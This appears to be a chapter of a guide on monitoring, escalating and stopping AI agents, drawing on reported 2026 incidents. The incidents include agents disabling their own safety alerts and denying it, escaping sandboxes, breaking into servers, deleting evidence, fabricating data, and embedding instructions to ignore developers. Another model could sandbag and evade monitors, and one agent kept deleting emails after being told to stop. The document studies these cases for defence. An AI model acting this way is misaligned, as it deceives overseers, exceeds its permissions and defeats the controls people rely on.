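Monitors also need checking, because agents can disable them. On 3 October 2026, an OpenAI coding agent that was repairing a testing system switched off automatic alerts to the company's security team. Its user had earlier told it not to send messages while searching Slack, a workplace chat program, and the agent treated this as a reason to suppress the alerts. Three days later, OpenAI discovered that another agent had removed the monitor from a program it was migrating, to match the version it was copying, and had then told the user that it had not removed the monitor. According to ABC Audio's *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026), both agents had considered whether to preserve the safeguards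 and had interpreted routine coding instructions as permission to weaken them. The second agent clearly misreported what it had done, but it is not known whether it did so deliberately, since OpenAI says it does not yet have a "satisfying explanation" for the behaviour.

The Korea Times' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own safety monitors* (2026) reports that OpenAI found several other agents launching software with monitoring switched off. A lack of alerts can mean that a monitor is disabled or that it has nothing to report. To tell which, staff can have a machine the agent can't access trigger a harmless test alert every hour, and treat a missing alert as an incident. OpenAI says it is adding automated probes that regularly test whether its controls work. Staff can also compare the programs that are running with those sending data to the monitor, which would reveal a missing monitor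 without anyone having to ask the agent that removed it.

### Reconciling records with outsiders' records

Reconciliation compares two records of the same events, kept by different parties, and flags whatever appears in only one. Suppose an agent can edit a shop's order database, which shows 409 orders for a day, while the payment company shows 412 payments. The agent may have deleted three orders, or three customers may have paid just before midnight and the database may have dated their orders the next day. Repeating the comparison a day later will match any late orders to their payments. The shop should match orders to payments one by one, because the totals can agree even when the records differ. If an agent deletes three real orders and creates three false ones, both records will still show 412.

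Comparing two records cannot reveal an error that both contain. If the agent charges a customer the wrong amount, the database and the payment company's records will both show that amount, and only the customer is likely to object.

Outside records can also reveal actions that an organisation never knew to look for. In September 2026 researchers outside OpenAI reported finding roughly 17,000 posts by its agents on DSEwiki, a German wiki for software developers that had received about 20 edits in the previous decade. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026) reports that the researchers rebuilt deleted pages from the wiki's edit history. A count of edits per day would have revealed the problem, but hardly anyone was watching the dormant site. In Anthropic's case, neither of the two affected organisations it had managed to reach had noticed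 the intrusions. A lack of complaints from outsiders is therefore weak evidence that an agent behaved well.

### Checking a random sample

Where no outside record exists, people can check some of the work by hand. If a share p of the records is damaged and someone checks n of them at random, the chance of finding at least one damaged record is

1 − (1 − p)^n

The chance that any one record is sound is 1 − p, so the chance that all n are sound is (1 − p)^n. In the address example, p is 0.01 and n is 300, which gives about 0.05. A check of 300 addresses therefore finds at least one error about 95% of the time, which is why the shop's plan compares 300 customers.

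If a sample of 300 records is clean, a damage rate of 1% or more is unlikely, but some records may still be damaged. If the agent had spoiled only 20 of the 20,000 addresses, a sample of 300 would include one just 26% of the time, and the shop would need to check about 3,000 to restore a 95% chance of finding one. As a rule of thumb, a 95% chance requires a sample of about three divided by the damage rate.

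The formula also assumes that the checker recognises a damaged record on sight. A wrong address looks as plausible as a right one, so the checker needs something to compare each record with. A checker who notices only half of the damaged records has a 78% chance of finding one in a sample of 300.

The assumption that the sample is random is the one that fails most badly with agents. If the agent chooses which 300 addresses to show, it can take them all from the 19,800 good ones. The reviewer will then find no faults, and a larger sample chosen the same way won't help. This can happen without any intent to mislead, because an agent asked for examples of its work may return the ones it has already verified.

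A predictable sample can leave most errors undetected. Suppose staff always check the first 300 customers and the agent keeps working until the check passes. It will probably correct the three or so wrong addresses among those customers and leave about 197 others wrong. Someone other than the agent should draw the sample after the agent has finished, using random numbers that the agent cannot see. They should draw it from the last clean copy, because a sample of the current table cannot include customers the agent deleted.

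An organisation with limited time should check larger samples of long jobs and jobs that may be impossible, plus a small random sample of easy jobs in case it has misjudged the risk. OpenAI found that no model had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks in ExploitGym, or 22%, yet those tasks made up 93% of the ones that agents discussed on their message board. Agents were also more likely to join the board the longer OpenAI let them work.

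### Having another model review the agent's actions

A reviewing model reads an agent's tool calls and flags those that look dangerous or outside the task. The auto-review feature in Codex, OpenAI's coding product, sends each tool call that needs elevated permissions to a second model before the call runs. The second model can block the call or prompt the user to confirm it, so it can prevent damage, whereas reviewing a sample of calls afterwards cannot.

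OpenAI later ran auto-review on a set of transcripts from the July attack. It reports that in preliminary experiments the reviewer would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each run tested. This is encouraging but weak evidence. OpenAI was testing its own product and gave neither the number of runs nor the exact share of actions flagged. Because the runs were already known to contain an attack, the test cannot show how often the reviewer would interrupt ordinary work. It also cannot show that the attack would have failed, because the July agents looked for another route when someone blocked one. A break-in is also probably easier for a reviewer to recognise than a botched address conversion.

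A reviewer that judges calls one at a time can also miss a deletion that looks reasonable by itself but breaks an instruction the user gave two hours earlier. OpenAI has since moved towards monitoring whole sessions. IT Brief New Zealand reports that the monitor can pause a session so that the user can review the case and decide whether the agent should continue. OpenAI had also found that its model retained instructions less reliably in long runs, where a reviewer that sees only a small part of the session would be least able to help.

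Reviewing models can be wrong, and even the best one in Dai and colleagues' test missed about half of the alterations. A reviewer that reads only the transcript may not notice an action missing from it, and one built on the same model as the agent may make the same mistakes. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Revises Agent Review as Researcher Flags Oversight Risk* (2026) reports that nothing automatically stopped either of OpenAI's October runs, and it cites a security researcher's warning that monitoring is unreliable when the monitored agent can disable it. OpenAI has since revised the review check.

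### Reading the chain of thought

A chain-of-thought monitor reads the agent's reasoning, usually together with its tool calls, and flags signs of a plan to cheat, deceive or get around a restriction. It can raise an alert before the agent acts. OpenAI says the July agents that tried to tamper with their logs were "highly explicit" about it in their reasoning. In one of Anthropic's incidents, the model Mythos 5 reasoned that publishing a malicious software package on the real internet would be "NOT okay", but then concluded that it was in a simulation and published the package. That reasoning would have justified an alert, but Anthropic was not monitoring the runs in real time.

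Chain-of-thought monitoring is much weaker against honest mistakes. An agent that never received an error message will report success, and its reasoning will show no sign of deception. The Replit agent's false claim about the rollback could easily have passed a chain-of-thought monitor, but attempting a restore would have disproved it.

OpenAI's current system combines several kinds of evidence, according to Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*. Probes first look for patterns in the model's internal activity. Reviewing models then read its reasoning and tool use, and investigative agents can read the whole transcript and decide whether a person should review it. When OpenAI replayed the July activity, the system alerted the security team about 30 minutes after the agents escaped their sandbox. OpenAI had the benefit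 of hindsight in this test, as it did in its earlier claim about its monitors.

A live case from September is better evidence. A model in training exploited a misconfiguration in DNS, the system that translates website names into network addresses, and reached the internet. The monitors flagged it within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later. However, this is only one success, reported without a count of misses, and it is unclear how much reading the model's reasoning contributed to the detection.

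Chain-of-thought monitoring may also be losing some of its value. Gizmodo's *OpenAI Says Humans Need to Be Able to Monitor How AI Thinks* describes a 2025 paper, whose co-authors included several OpenAI researchers, that called the technique valuable but "fragile". OpenAI's *Safety overview* (3 September 2026) announced that GPT-6 Astra's monitorability (roughly, how well a monitor can detect misbehaviour from what the model writes) was lower than GPT-5.6 Sol's. The model's system card calls the decrease "substantial", according to The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model*.

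Astra includes less incriminating information in its reasoning than Sol did. It is also better at controlling what it writes there, scoring 60.9% to Sol's 16.1%, according to Forkast. In tests that pushed Astra to evade monitoring, it could deliberately underperform without being detected, and it sometimes got past OpenAI's internal monitors on certain sabotage tasks.

Those results come largely from tests in which OpenAI instructed Astra to evade its monitors, so they show what it can do more than what it tends to do. OpenAI found no evidence of hidden messages in ordinary-looking reasoning, and it thinks the risk may be mostly limited to tasks that need little reasoning. It also reports that, in a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra received roughly half as many flags for more serious misbehaviour as Sol.

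The lower number of flags may be a sign of better alignment, as OpenAI claims, but it could also result from the monitors seeing less, which OpenAI says is the case with Astra. If the flags depended even partly on the reasoning text, counting them cannot distinguish between these explanations. A fairer comparison would take a random sample of unflagged runs from both models and check what the agents did to the systems they worked on.

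### Why most alerts can be false

Even a good monitor produces mostly false alarms when concealed failures are rare. Suppose 10 of an organisation's 100,000 agent runs conceal a failure, and its monitor catches 90% of those and wrongly flags 1% of the rest. It will flag 9 concealed failures and about 1,000 harmless runs, so fewer than 1 alert in 100 is real. At ten minutes per alert, staff would spend about 168 hours finding the nine cases, and most people would start dismissing alerts long before they finished.

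Now add another check with the same error rates, which makes its mistakes independently of the first.

| When staff get an alert | Concealed failures flagged, of 10 | False alerts | Share of alerts that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| One monitor flags the run | 9 | About 1,000 | 0.9% |
| Both checks flag it | 8.1 | About 10 | 45% |
| Either check flags it | 9.9 | About 1,990 | 0.5% |

Requiring both checks to agree reduces false alerts from a thousand to ten, but the organisation then misses on average nearly two of the ten concealed failures instead of one. That is a good trade for routine work. For an agent that can do irreversible damage, it may be better to act when either check flags a run and accept the extra alerts.

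The improvement depends on the checks being independent. If the second check repeats half of the first one's false alarms, about 500 remain. Two models that read the same transcript could well share that many false alarms, because the same odd but harmless phrase can mislead both. Pairing a transcript monitor with a database check is better because they examine different evidence. The second check can also be slow and thorough, since it only needs to run on the thousand or so flagged runs.

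An organisation cannot fill in this table exactly because it doesn't know how many failures its agents have concealed. It can plant faults, as in the drills, to estimate what share a monitor catches, and use runs that people have checked by hand to estimate the false alarm rate. A spokesperson quoted in Financial Express' *OpenAI pauses AI model training second time in 3 months* said that most of the activity OpenAI flagged in its review of past agent behaviour was routine research, which seems to fit the table's arithmetic.

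### Searching old transcripts

Logs may still hold evidence of a failure that nobody caught at the time. On 23 July 2026, two days after OpenAI disclosed its part in the Hugging Face attack, Anthropic began searching its past cybersecurity evaluations for signs that Claude had reached the internet. It stopped all such evaluations that day, and by the next day it had identified all three incidents. The earliest, from April, had gone unnoticed for close to three months.

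The search covered 141,006 runs, of which six were involved in the incidents. That is about 1 in 23,500, rarer than in the hypothetical example above. A random sample of 300 runs would have had about a 1% chance of including any of the six, and a sample of 10,000 would still have missed them all about 65% of the time. A general monitor with a 1% false alarm rate would have wrongly flagged about 1,400 runs. Anthropic could find the six quickly because OpenAI's disclosure had given it something specific to look for in every run. A search that narrow would not necessarily have found an agent that misreported its results without going online. Anthropic has been discussing an independent review with METR that would include access to all the transcripts.

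OpenAI's review of its roughly 50 petabytes of agent data is much larger and slower. Seetharaman, Satter and Horwitz (25 September 2026) reported in *OpenAI works to understand full scope of agent activity* that OpenAI had found roughly two dozen incidents by mid-September, according to one person briefed on the matter, and that the number was still rising. Outside researchers had uncovered many of the incidents, and OpenAI had missed some for months. Australia's prime minister said that agents broke into a government health data portal in June and that OpenAI discovered the break-in in August.

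A search's results should be interpreted in light of its scope. Reuters had earlier reported that OpenAI's lawyers discouraged investigators of the Hugging Face breach from looking into other incidents, which OpenAI denies. If the report is right, the early counts are weak evidence of how many other incidents there were. OpenAI did use models to review the reasoning, actions and outputs of millions of past runs, and found that cheating had increased over the training runs that contributed to the attack. But a search that relies on reasoning text will find less in the logs of a model like Astra, so investigators should also search network and database logs.

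An organisation can estimate how many incidents it has missed by running two separate searches and comparing the results. Suppose staff find 20 incidents, outside reviewers find 15, and 10 appear on both lists. The reviewers found half of the incidents that staff found. If they also found half of all incidents, there were about 30 in total, and the two searches together found 25. The real total is probably higher than 30, because two searches tend to find the same obvious cases and miss the same subtle ones.

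## Deciding when to escalate and who may stop an agent

Whoever receives an alert has to decide how serious it is, whom to wake, and whether to stop the agent before anyone knows what happened. Better detection doesn't settle these questions. On 27 June, OpenAI's responders had already traced the suspicious activity to its source when they advised letting the run continue.

### Why ordinary severity scales rank agent incidents too low

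Most severity scales measure the harm so far, usually in affected customers or minutes of outage. That works for a failed disk, but it can underrate an agent, which can be dangerous before it has harmed anyone and may look for other ways to cause damage. OpenAI's agents reached the internet in May and took administrator control of a server in June, but caused no outage until 4 July. A scale based on outages would have given everything before that date the lowest rating. The count of affected records may also be unreliable, because it may come from the agent itself.

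IANS's *OpenAI's Postmortem Recasts the Hugging Face Breach as an Incident Response Failure* (2026) advises organisations to define in advance when unexpected agent behaviour becomes an incident. Its suggested thresholds include unauthorised access, scanning, and attempts to bypass controls, even if they cause no harm. OpenAI is developing similar triggers, such as attempts to get around a boundary and unauthorised coordination between agents, but lists like these don't show how severe an incident is.

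One way to rank an incident is to start with an ordinary severity scale and add four questions about the agent. The shop's ordinary scale might look like this.

| Level | Harm so far | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Low | No affected customers and no outage | The owner reviews it the next working day |
| Moderate | Up to 100 customers, or an outage of up to 30 minutes | The on-call engineer investigates within the hour |
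| High | More than 100 customers, or an outage of up to two hours | The on-call engineer contains it at once and calls the owner |
| Critical | Most customers, or a longer outage | The same, and an incident lead takes charge |

The four questions need evidence that doesn't come from the agent.

| Question | What can answer it |
|---|---|
| Did the agent exceed its authority? | Its written instructions and permissions, compared with other systems' logs |
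| Did it misreport? | An independent check of its claims |
| Can it still act? | A list of running sessions, and a test that systems refuse its credentials |
| Could other copies do the same? | The inventory, searched for the same model, instructions or access |

An incident goes up one level if the agent exceeded its authority and one level if it misreported. In either case, it goes up another level if the agent can still act, and another if other copies could repeat the behavior. If the agent did neither, the incident keeps its ordinary level. Otherwise most formatting errors would be escalated, because an agent can nearly always still act when someone notices a problem.

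Responders get 30 minutes to find out whether the agent exceeded its authority or misreported anything. If they can't tell by then, they assume it did. A failed attempt to get past a control also counts as exceeding authority. Responders can apply these rules only if someone has written down what the agent may do. In a hacking test, for instance, scanning may be part of the job, so responders need to know which machines the agent may scan.

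In one example, the shop's coding agent releases a faulty update that takes the website down for 40 minutes and stops 2,000 customers from ordering. The incident ranks as high on the ordinary scale, and it keeps that rank because the agent had permission to release the update and reported the failure accurately.

In the other case, the agent finds another team's password while tidying a test copy of the database at night, and uses it to read the live customer table. It then reports that it touched only the test copy. No customer notices and nothing goes down, so the incident ranks low on the ordinary scale. But the agent exceeded its authority and misreported what it did, the password still works, and two other instances of the agent can read the file that contains it. Three of those answers are enough to make the incident critical.

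The step sizes are a matter of judgement. Before adopting the scale, an organisation could apply it to last year's incidents and count how often it would have woken people unnecessarily.

### When stopping is worth the cost

The engineer also has to decide whether to stop the agent. Let p be the chance that the activity is harmful, L the loss avoided by stopping now, and C the cost of stopping. Letting the agent continue costs p × L on average, so the engineer should stop it when

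p × L > C

This is the same as p > C/L. If stopping costs $20,000 and would avoid a loss of $2 million, the threshold is 1%, so an engineer who is 98% sure that the activity is harmless should still stop the agent.

Most stops under this rule can turn out to be unnecessary. If the shop stops 100 jobs that each have a 1% chance of being harmful, it spends $2 million and on average prevents one $2 million loss. Staff will remember the 99 unnecessary stops, but those alone don't show that the threshold is wrong.

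The chance p depends heavily on the evidence. *OpenAI Deploys GPT-5.4 to Monitor AI Agents for Misalignment Risks* (Ellis, 2026) reports that a monitor of OpenAI's internal coding agents raised about 1,000 moderate alerts and none at the highest severity over tens of millions of runs. Many of the alerts came from deliberate tests. The low alert rate suggests that p is tiny for a run that nothing has flagged, although it doesn't measure the rate of harm because monitors miss things. In the earlier example of a monitor with many false alarms, 0.9% of its alerts were real. At that rate the expected loss is $18,000, slightly too low to justify a stop that costs $20,000. When a second, independent check also flagged the run, the share of real alerts rose to 45% and the expected loss to $900,000.

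L is the loss that stopping now, rather than half an hour later, would avoid. It excludes data the agent has already deleted and damage that the later stop would still prevent. If the $2 million loss is equally likely to happen at any time in the next ten hours, waiting half an hour puts 5% of it, or $100,000, at risk. With p at 10%, the wait costs $10,000 on average, so it makes sense to run a quick check first if it is likely to show whether the agent should be stopped. But an agent that can delete things may do all its damage at once, as the one at PocketOS did in nine seconds.

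Pausing the agent during the check is usually better than waiting or ending the job. If a half-hour pause costs $500, the threshold falls to 0.025%, and almost any credible alert will justify pausing.

### Uncertain odds and expensive stops

An engineer woken at 3 a.m. can't tell a 0.5% chance from a 2% chance, but if L and C are fixed, the engineer can apply the rule using only the average value of p. An engineer who thinks p is equally likely to be 0.1% or 5% should use 2.55% and stop the agent. The common mistake is to settle on the harmless explanation because it seems more likely, and then treat p as zero.

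OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes the company's current rule, which doesn't require a numerical estimate. An alert about a likely violation of a critical security boundary goes to the safety, security and research teams. If they can't conclusively show within 30 minutes that it is a false positive, they are expected to pause the activity. This puts the burden of proof on whoever wants to continue, which is sensible when L is much larger than C.

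Stopping an agent on a false alarm can still be very disruptive. After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release. After a model reached the internet in September, it paused training of its most advanced models for 11 days and resumed on 1 October, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI expands AI safety monitoring after agents breach restricted environments*. Both pauses followed real breaches, but pauses of the same scale after a false alarm would be just as disruptive. OpenAI estimates that monitoring also takes roughly 20% of the computing power used to run the monitored models. An organisation should estimate C and L for each agent beforehand, because the cost of stopping is obvious during an incident, while the loss avoided is still hypothetical.

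Some services can't safely halt, so the rule has to cover more than two options. The total for each option is its cost plus the expected loss that remains. Suppose an agent schedules deliveries of medical supplies, L is $2 million and p is 5%. A full stop would cost $150,000 in missed deliveries.

| Option | Cost of the option | Expected loss that remains | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave the agent running | $0 | $100,000 | $100,000 |
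| Stop it completely | $150,000 | $0 | $150,000 |
| Let it propose deliveries that staff must approve | $15,000 | $10,000 | $25,000 |

Stopping the agent is the worst choice here, and requiring staff approval is by far the best, assuming staff would catch 90% of the harm. They would have to check the proposed deliveries against the hospitals' own orders, because the agent's explanations could also be wrong.

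When stopping an agent could injure people, comparing dollar amounts isn't enough. The plan should name a safe state for the service and the people who will take over. *Deployment corrections* (2023) made a broader case for such planning, exploring contingency plans for dangerous AI models that get past pre-release checks. If nobody can take over a vital service, an agent shouldn't be running it alone.

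### Who may stop an agent

Stop authority is the right, assigned in advance, to halt an agent without further approval. The on-call engineer needs it most, because that person is awake and has the alert. The agent's owner and the security team should have it too, and none of them should be able to veto another's stop. Restarting the agent should require approval from someone outside the team that runs the job, because a stop disrupts that team's work, while the harm from the agent may fall on others.

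OpenAI lets the people it pages end an experiment, but its published rule doesn't cover disagreements between teams about whether an alert is false. A plan should settle this in advance. The simplest rule is that any team can pause the work if it thinks the alert may be real, and all the teams must agree before the work resumes.

A plan also needs a default for when nobody answers. In August, OpenAI was working on a way to end evaluations automatically if paged staff didn't respond within a short time. By November, its systems stopped work automatically when monitoring found that a model in training had reached the internet, according to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026). OpenAI's Control Room system can also halt a research job's output within 35 seconds of an order. It works from the infrastructure that runs the models, so each research project doesn't need its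 own off switch. The main delay is then the 30 minutes allowed for the decision.

The on-call engineer will often need a specialist in model behaviour who can say whether the behaviour is familiar, which other agents may share it, and which records would help to explain it. A large organisation can put such specialists on their own on-call rota. The shop rents its model, so it needs an emergency number for the vendor, which it should test by calling one night. The engineer should send the specialist the answers to the four questions, the location of the transcript, and a list of the agent's claims that someone has checked. The engineer should pause the agent without waiting for the specialist.

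### Why the agent's word cannot close an incident

An agent's assurance that everything is fine should never close an incident or lower its level. In September, OpenAI described six cases of misbehaviour, several of which involved models giving false accounts of events or omitting them. Fried and Sabin's *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* (2026) reports that models in training aimed to conceal mistakes and invent missing historical data. ITPro's *OpenAI reveals six more rogue AI incidents* reports that another model, after failing to find some earnings figures, made them up and presented them as data from the source the user had requested.

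Two of the cases involved the summaries an agent writes so it can continue a long job after its earlier history no longer fits in its memory. Fried and Sabin report that OpenAI found 27 summaries in which an unreleased model had inserted instructions to itself, including directions to ignore messages from its developers. A responder who resumes an agent from its own summary and asks what happened may therefore find that the agent no longer follows instructions, or that it repeats the same false account, which adds no independent evidence.

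A lack of alerts isn't enough reason to close an incident, because agents can weaken the monitoring that triggers them. OpenAI's agents did so in October, and ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Flags AI Misalignment As Agents Turned Off Safety Alerts* (2026) reports that the company is assessing whether its models have a wider tendency to avoid being monitored.

### When misbehaviour never reaches the security team

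An agent that breaks into its own company's server concerns both the security team, which looks for breaches and intruders, and the alignment team, which studies whether models behave as their developers intend. Each team may assume that the other is responsible. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* describes separate plans for AI safety incidents and cybersecurity incidents. Separate plans can work if someone sends each event to the right team, but that person has to diagnose the event before the response has started.

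How a company classifies an event can determine who hears about it. According to a comment in Global Security Mag, when the agents used an outside site as a message channel, the company first classed this as misalignment rather than a security incident, and it became public only when researchers published their findings. The comment draws on research by a security vendor, and such vendors have an interest in calling things security problems. Still, SiliconANGLE reports that OpenAI itself acknowledged that neither it nor the industry had a standard for reporting misalignment, including cases that look nothing like a security incident.

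OpenAI's technical report accepts that agent behaviour doesn't always fit the traditional categories. Its reform adds a protocol for misalignment to the existing AI safety plan, with four parts:

- triggers for escalation, with a response for each level of severity
- a procedure for assessing and passing on reports from monitors and employees
- a clearer list of the teams that must take part
- decision rights over pausing activity, isolating systems, notifying others and approving restoration

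These are the right things to settle, but most were still only planned in August. The report doesn't give the severity levels or the job titles of the people who would decide. It includes a promise to set thresholds for training runs, to separate problems that need immediate containment from ones that can wait until the next run.

Later changes addressed some of this. Since September, any employee may flag suspected misalignment, and those who believe OpenAI should disclose an incident can go to senior leadership if colleagues overrule them, Fried and Sabin report. That protects people who raise concerns, but their reports go to senior safety and alignment leaders, who decide whether to investigate further, according to The Indian Express's *OpenAI discloses new AI misalignment incidents*. Unless those leaders also alert the security team, the old gap could remain. Later that month, OpenAI's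 *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* called for structured safety documentation before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. Its guidelines include investigations of misalignment incidents, so an unexplained incident could, in principle, delay training.

OpenAI's monitoring now uses separate automated investigators for security and alignment. NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Reveals How It Plans To Stop AI Agents* reports that the security investigator looks for events that may need intervention, such as an agent escaping its sandbox. The alignment investigator looks for behaviour worth studying, according to OpenAI. The division makes sense for analysis, but an agent's lie about a backup may be treated as only a research matter until someone needs the backup. It would be safer to put every agent incident in one queue that both teams can see, and to classify it after containment.

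Better communication between teams would not have fixed everything. IANS reports that Jake Williams, one of its experts, argues that OpenAI's security team knew agents were exploiting the package server and failed to add enough monitoring, which he calls "nothing short of negligence". That is a strong charge when nobody outside has seen the team's reasoning, but he is right that the team already had important facts. It therefore also needed a rule that made stopping the agents the default.

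The Indian Express reports that Anthropic, Meta and Moonshot AI also disclosed misalignment incidents months after they happened. Anthropic did, however, halt its cybersecurity evaluations as soon as it began looking for break-ins.

### Agents that ask for help

An agent can also escalate to a person by reporting that it is stuck, asking for permission, or admitting a mistake. Developers train models to do this. OpenAI's *Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models* (2025) says the company trained GPT-5 to acknowledge its limits or ask for clarification when a task was impossibly large or poorly specified.

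The same work, done with Apollo Research, tested other models for covert actions, in which a model deliberately withholds or distorts information relevant to the task. Further training cut the rate of these actions from 13% to 0.4% for o3 and from 8.7% to 0.3% for o4-mini. However, some serious failures remained, and the models may have behaved better partly because they recognised the tests.

Training can also teach an agent not to ask. The agents in the July attack rarely gave up on any ExploitGym task, even the ones that no model had ever solved. In one training task that OpenAI describes, an agent had to give a social media post an exact time, but the interface offered no way to set it. The agent could have reported the problem, but it gained administrator rights and used them to change the time. It was rewarded for this, which would tend to reinforce the behaviour.

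Newer tests measure the problem more directly. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* says that the evaluations for GPT-6.2 cover whether models conceal or misrepresent obstacles that prevent them from finishing a task. Tests may overstate or understate how well models behave in real use. In one study, models that often reasoned about what a test was looking for respected warnings more often in production than in comparable tests. Models that did better in the tests still tended to do better in production. The shop can therefore use the tests to choose between models, but not to predict how often its own agent will ask for help.

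A lack of escalation is weak evidence that a job went well and no evidence against concealment. Suppose that out of 1,000 jobs, 900 go well, 80 hit a problem that the agent reports three times out of four, and 20 end in a failure that the agent conceals. The agent escalates 60 jobs and stays silent on 940. Concealed failures make up 2% of all jobs and 2.1% of the silent ones, so a silent job is slightly more likely than the average job to involve concealment. That rate is above the shop's threshold of 1%, so the silent jobs still need independent checks.

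An agent's request for help is useful if it reaches the right person. Agents normally ask the user who set the task, but that user may be asleep, lack the authority to decide, or simply click "approve". Requests that involve new credentials, irreversible deletions or a disabled safeguard should also go to the on-call engineer. The agent's instructions should make clear that "I could not do this" is an acceptable result, and managers shouldn't count it as a failure when they compare agents.

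## Stopping agents and removing what they leave behind

Once someone has decided to stop an agent, the order of the steps affects how much more damage it can do and how much evidence survives. For an agent on an organisation's own servers, a sensible order is:

1. Save whatever would disappear when the run ends, such as the machine's memory, its list of running programs and its open network connections, if this takes only a minute or two.
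2. Cut the agent's network and write access.
3. Revoke its credentials.
4. End the run.
5. Look for other copies of the agent, jobs it scheduled and agents it started.

Cutting an agent's access comes before revoking its credentials because cutting access works even if nobody knows which credentials the agent has. PocketOS's agent used a token that nobody had given it, so revoking only its assigned credentials would have left that token working. If a credential fails, an agent that still has a network connection may also look for another way to get access.

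Responders revoke an agent's credentials before stopping its run because the credentials can remain valid after the run ends. OpenAI reports that on 9 July agents obtained tokens for its package server that were valid for a year. A scheduled job or a second copy of the agent can also start using the same credentials minutes after an engineer ends the first run.

*Operator incident response*, a guide from the makers of OpenClaw, uses a different order for a suspected break-in. It puts ending the main process first and collecting evidence last. OpenClaw is an agent program that people run on their own computers and control through chat apps. This order is reasonable for one program on one computer, where ending the process cuts off nearly everything at once. But OpenClaw keeps its log in a temporary folder by default, and many computers empty such folders when they restart, so the owner should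 copy the log before restarting.

### When evidence has to wait

Saving evidence should wait if the agent is still deleting, sending out or spending something that nobody can get back. Suppose copying a machine's memory takes three minutes and the agent is deleting 200 records a minute. The agent would delete 600 more records during the copy, and the database's own log probably shows the deletions anyway. The better the logs kept outside the machine, the less evidence an engineer loses by cutting access first. On many virtual machines, the engineer can do both at once by freezing the whole machine, which stops the agent and preserves the machine's memory, although any work the agent has already started on other machines will continue.

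Responders can also lose evidence by waiting. At 17:11 on 19 July, 26 minutes before OpenAI's responders began stopping the runs, someone or something deleted software containers and storage volumes that the agents had created. OpenAI doesn't identify who deleted them, but the timing suggests the agents did.

Responders should also copy an agent's files before deleting them. OpenAI preserved the files from the agents' outside storage account and arranged their removal. Those files included the Hugging Face credentials that led OpenAI to connect the two incidents.

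### Why a message in the chat may not stop an agent

In February 2026 Summer Yue, Meta's director of AI alignment, asked an OpenClaw agent to suggest which emails in her inbox to archive or delete, and to do nothing until she told it to, but it started deleting emails anyway. Screenshots described by Willison show that she wrote "Do not do that" at 6:01 pm, "Stop don't do anything" at 6:02 and "STOP OPENCLAW" at 6:03, while the agent carried on. She couldn't stop it from her phone and had to run to the computer it was using, according to PC Gamer's *I had to run to my Mac mini like I was defusing* (2026). She lost hundreds of emails, according to an AI-generated summary in OECD's *Meta AI Director's Emails Deleted by Rogue OpenClaw AI Agent* (2026).

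Yue blamed compaction, in which the program shortens a long conversation to fit in the model's memory. Her workflow had worked for weeks on a small test inbox, but her real inbox was large enough to trigger compaction, and her instruction was lost. Losing the instruction could explain why the agent began deleting, but not why three later messages failed to stop it.

The likely reason is that the messages never triggered OpenClaw's stop mechanism. OpenClaw compares each message with a fixed list of phrases and aborts the run if the whole message matches one. It passes any other message to the model as text, and the model may not act on it. Someone replied to Yue that the single word "stop" would have worked. Release notes from OpenClaw (2026) show that the next day's version added "stop openclaw" and "do not do that" to the list, so the agent had presumably received both as ordinary text.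 PC Gamer's reporter wondered whether the episode was real, since the evidence is Yue's own posts, but the release notes support this part of it.

OpenClaw's *Chat commands, aborting tasks, and stopping a run* currently lists all three of Yue's messages as stop commands. Frightened users will still think of phrases that aren't listed, such as "Stop deleting my email." By default, OpenClaw passes an unlisted message to the model only when the model next finishes a step. Yue's agent had written a comment in its code about looping until everything old was gone. If that loop ran inside a single command, the model may not have seen her messages until much of the damage was done.

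Other products also reserve exact words for commands. Anthropic's *Commands Claude Tag understands* lists words that trigger a fixed action, such as restarting a stuck session, instead of a normal reply from the model. Such a command is much better than a request because it doesn't depend on the model's cooperation, but it may stop less than the user expects:

- OpenClaw's stop command also clears queued messages and stops any agents that the run started, according to OpenClaw's *fix(auto-reply): expand standalone stop phrases*. For programs running in the background, however, the documentation tells users to ask the agent to end them.
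- The command ends a session but leaves OpenClaw's main process running, as All Things How explains.
- Since September, some interrupted tasks resume after a restart, according to OpenClaw's *Release notes* (2026). The feature covers "eligible" tasks, which may exclude ones that a user stopped on purpose.

The surest way to stop an agent is therefore to cut off its access at the system it is changing. If Yue's agent reached her inbox through a permission she could withdraw in her email settings, she might have been able to stop it from her phone. That setting is worth finding before giving an agent access.

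### Read-only mode and half-finished changes

Read-only mode lets an agent keep working while people investigate. The database has to enforce it, because an instruction to change nothing can get lost, as Yue's did. A read-only agent that can read stored secrets may still use them to gain more access. During the July attack, agents took signing material from Hugging Face's systems, forged a pass with it, and used the pass to download a private 731 MB file. Read-only mode should therefore exclude secrets and block outgoing traffic. The agent can also still misreport, as the shop's monitoring agent could even though it was read-only from the start.

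Fully stopping an agent partway through a change can itself cause damage. Suppose the shop's coding agent is converting 20,000 addresses to a new format and an engineer stops it after 12,000. The website then has to handle two formats, and the shop may print unusable labels for one group until someone works out which addresses are which. The agent could instead work in batches of 500 and run each batch as a transaction, a set of changes that a database applies completely or not at all. If the engineer then cuts the connection, the database undoes the unfinished batch, and staff know where the job stopped.

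A database transaction can't undo a request that has already gone to another company. *Panic Stop*, from the documentation for another agent program, GoClaw, lists network requests in progress among the limits of the program's emergency stop. If the shop's support agent requests a refund and an engineer stops it before the reply arrives, the payment company may still pay the customer, while the shop's database shows no refund. An employee who notices the missing refund and issues it again will then pay the customer twice. After any sudden stop, staff should check the outside company's records before repeating an unfinished action.

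### What later agents can find

After an agent incident, responders also have to remove ordinary text the agent left behind, such as a note in a shared folder, because a later agent may read it and act on it.

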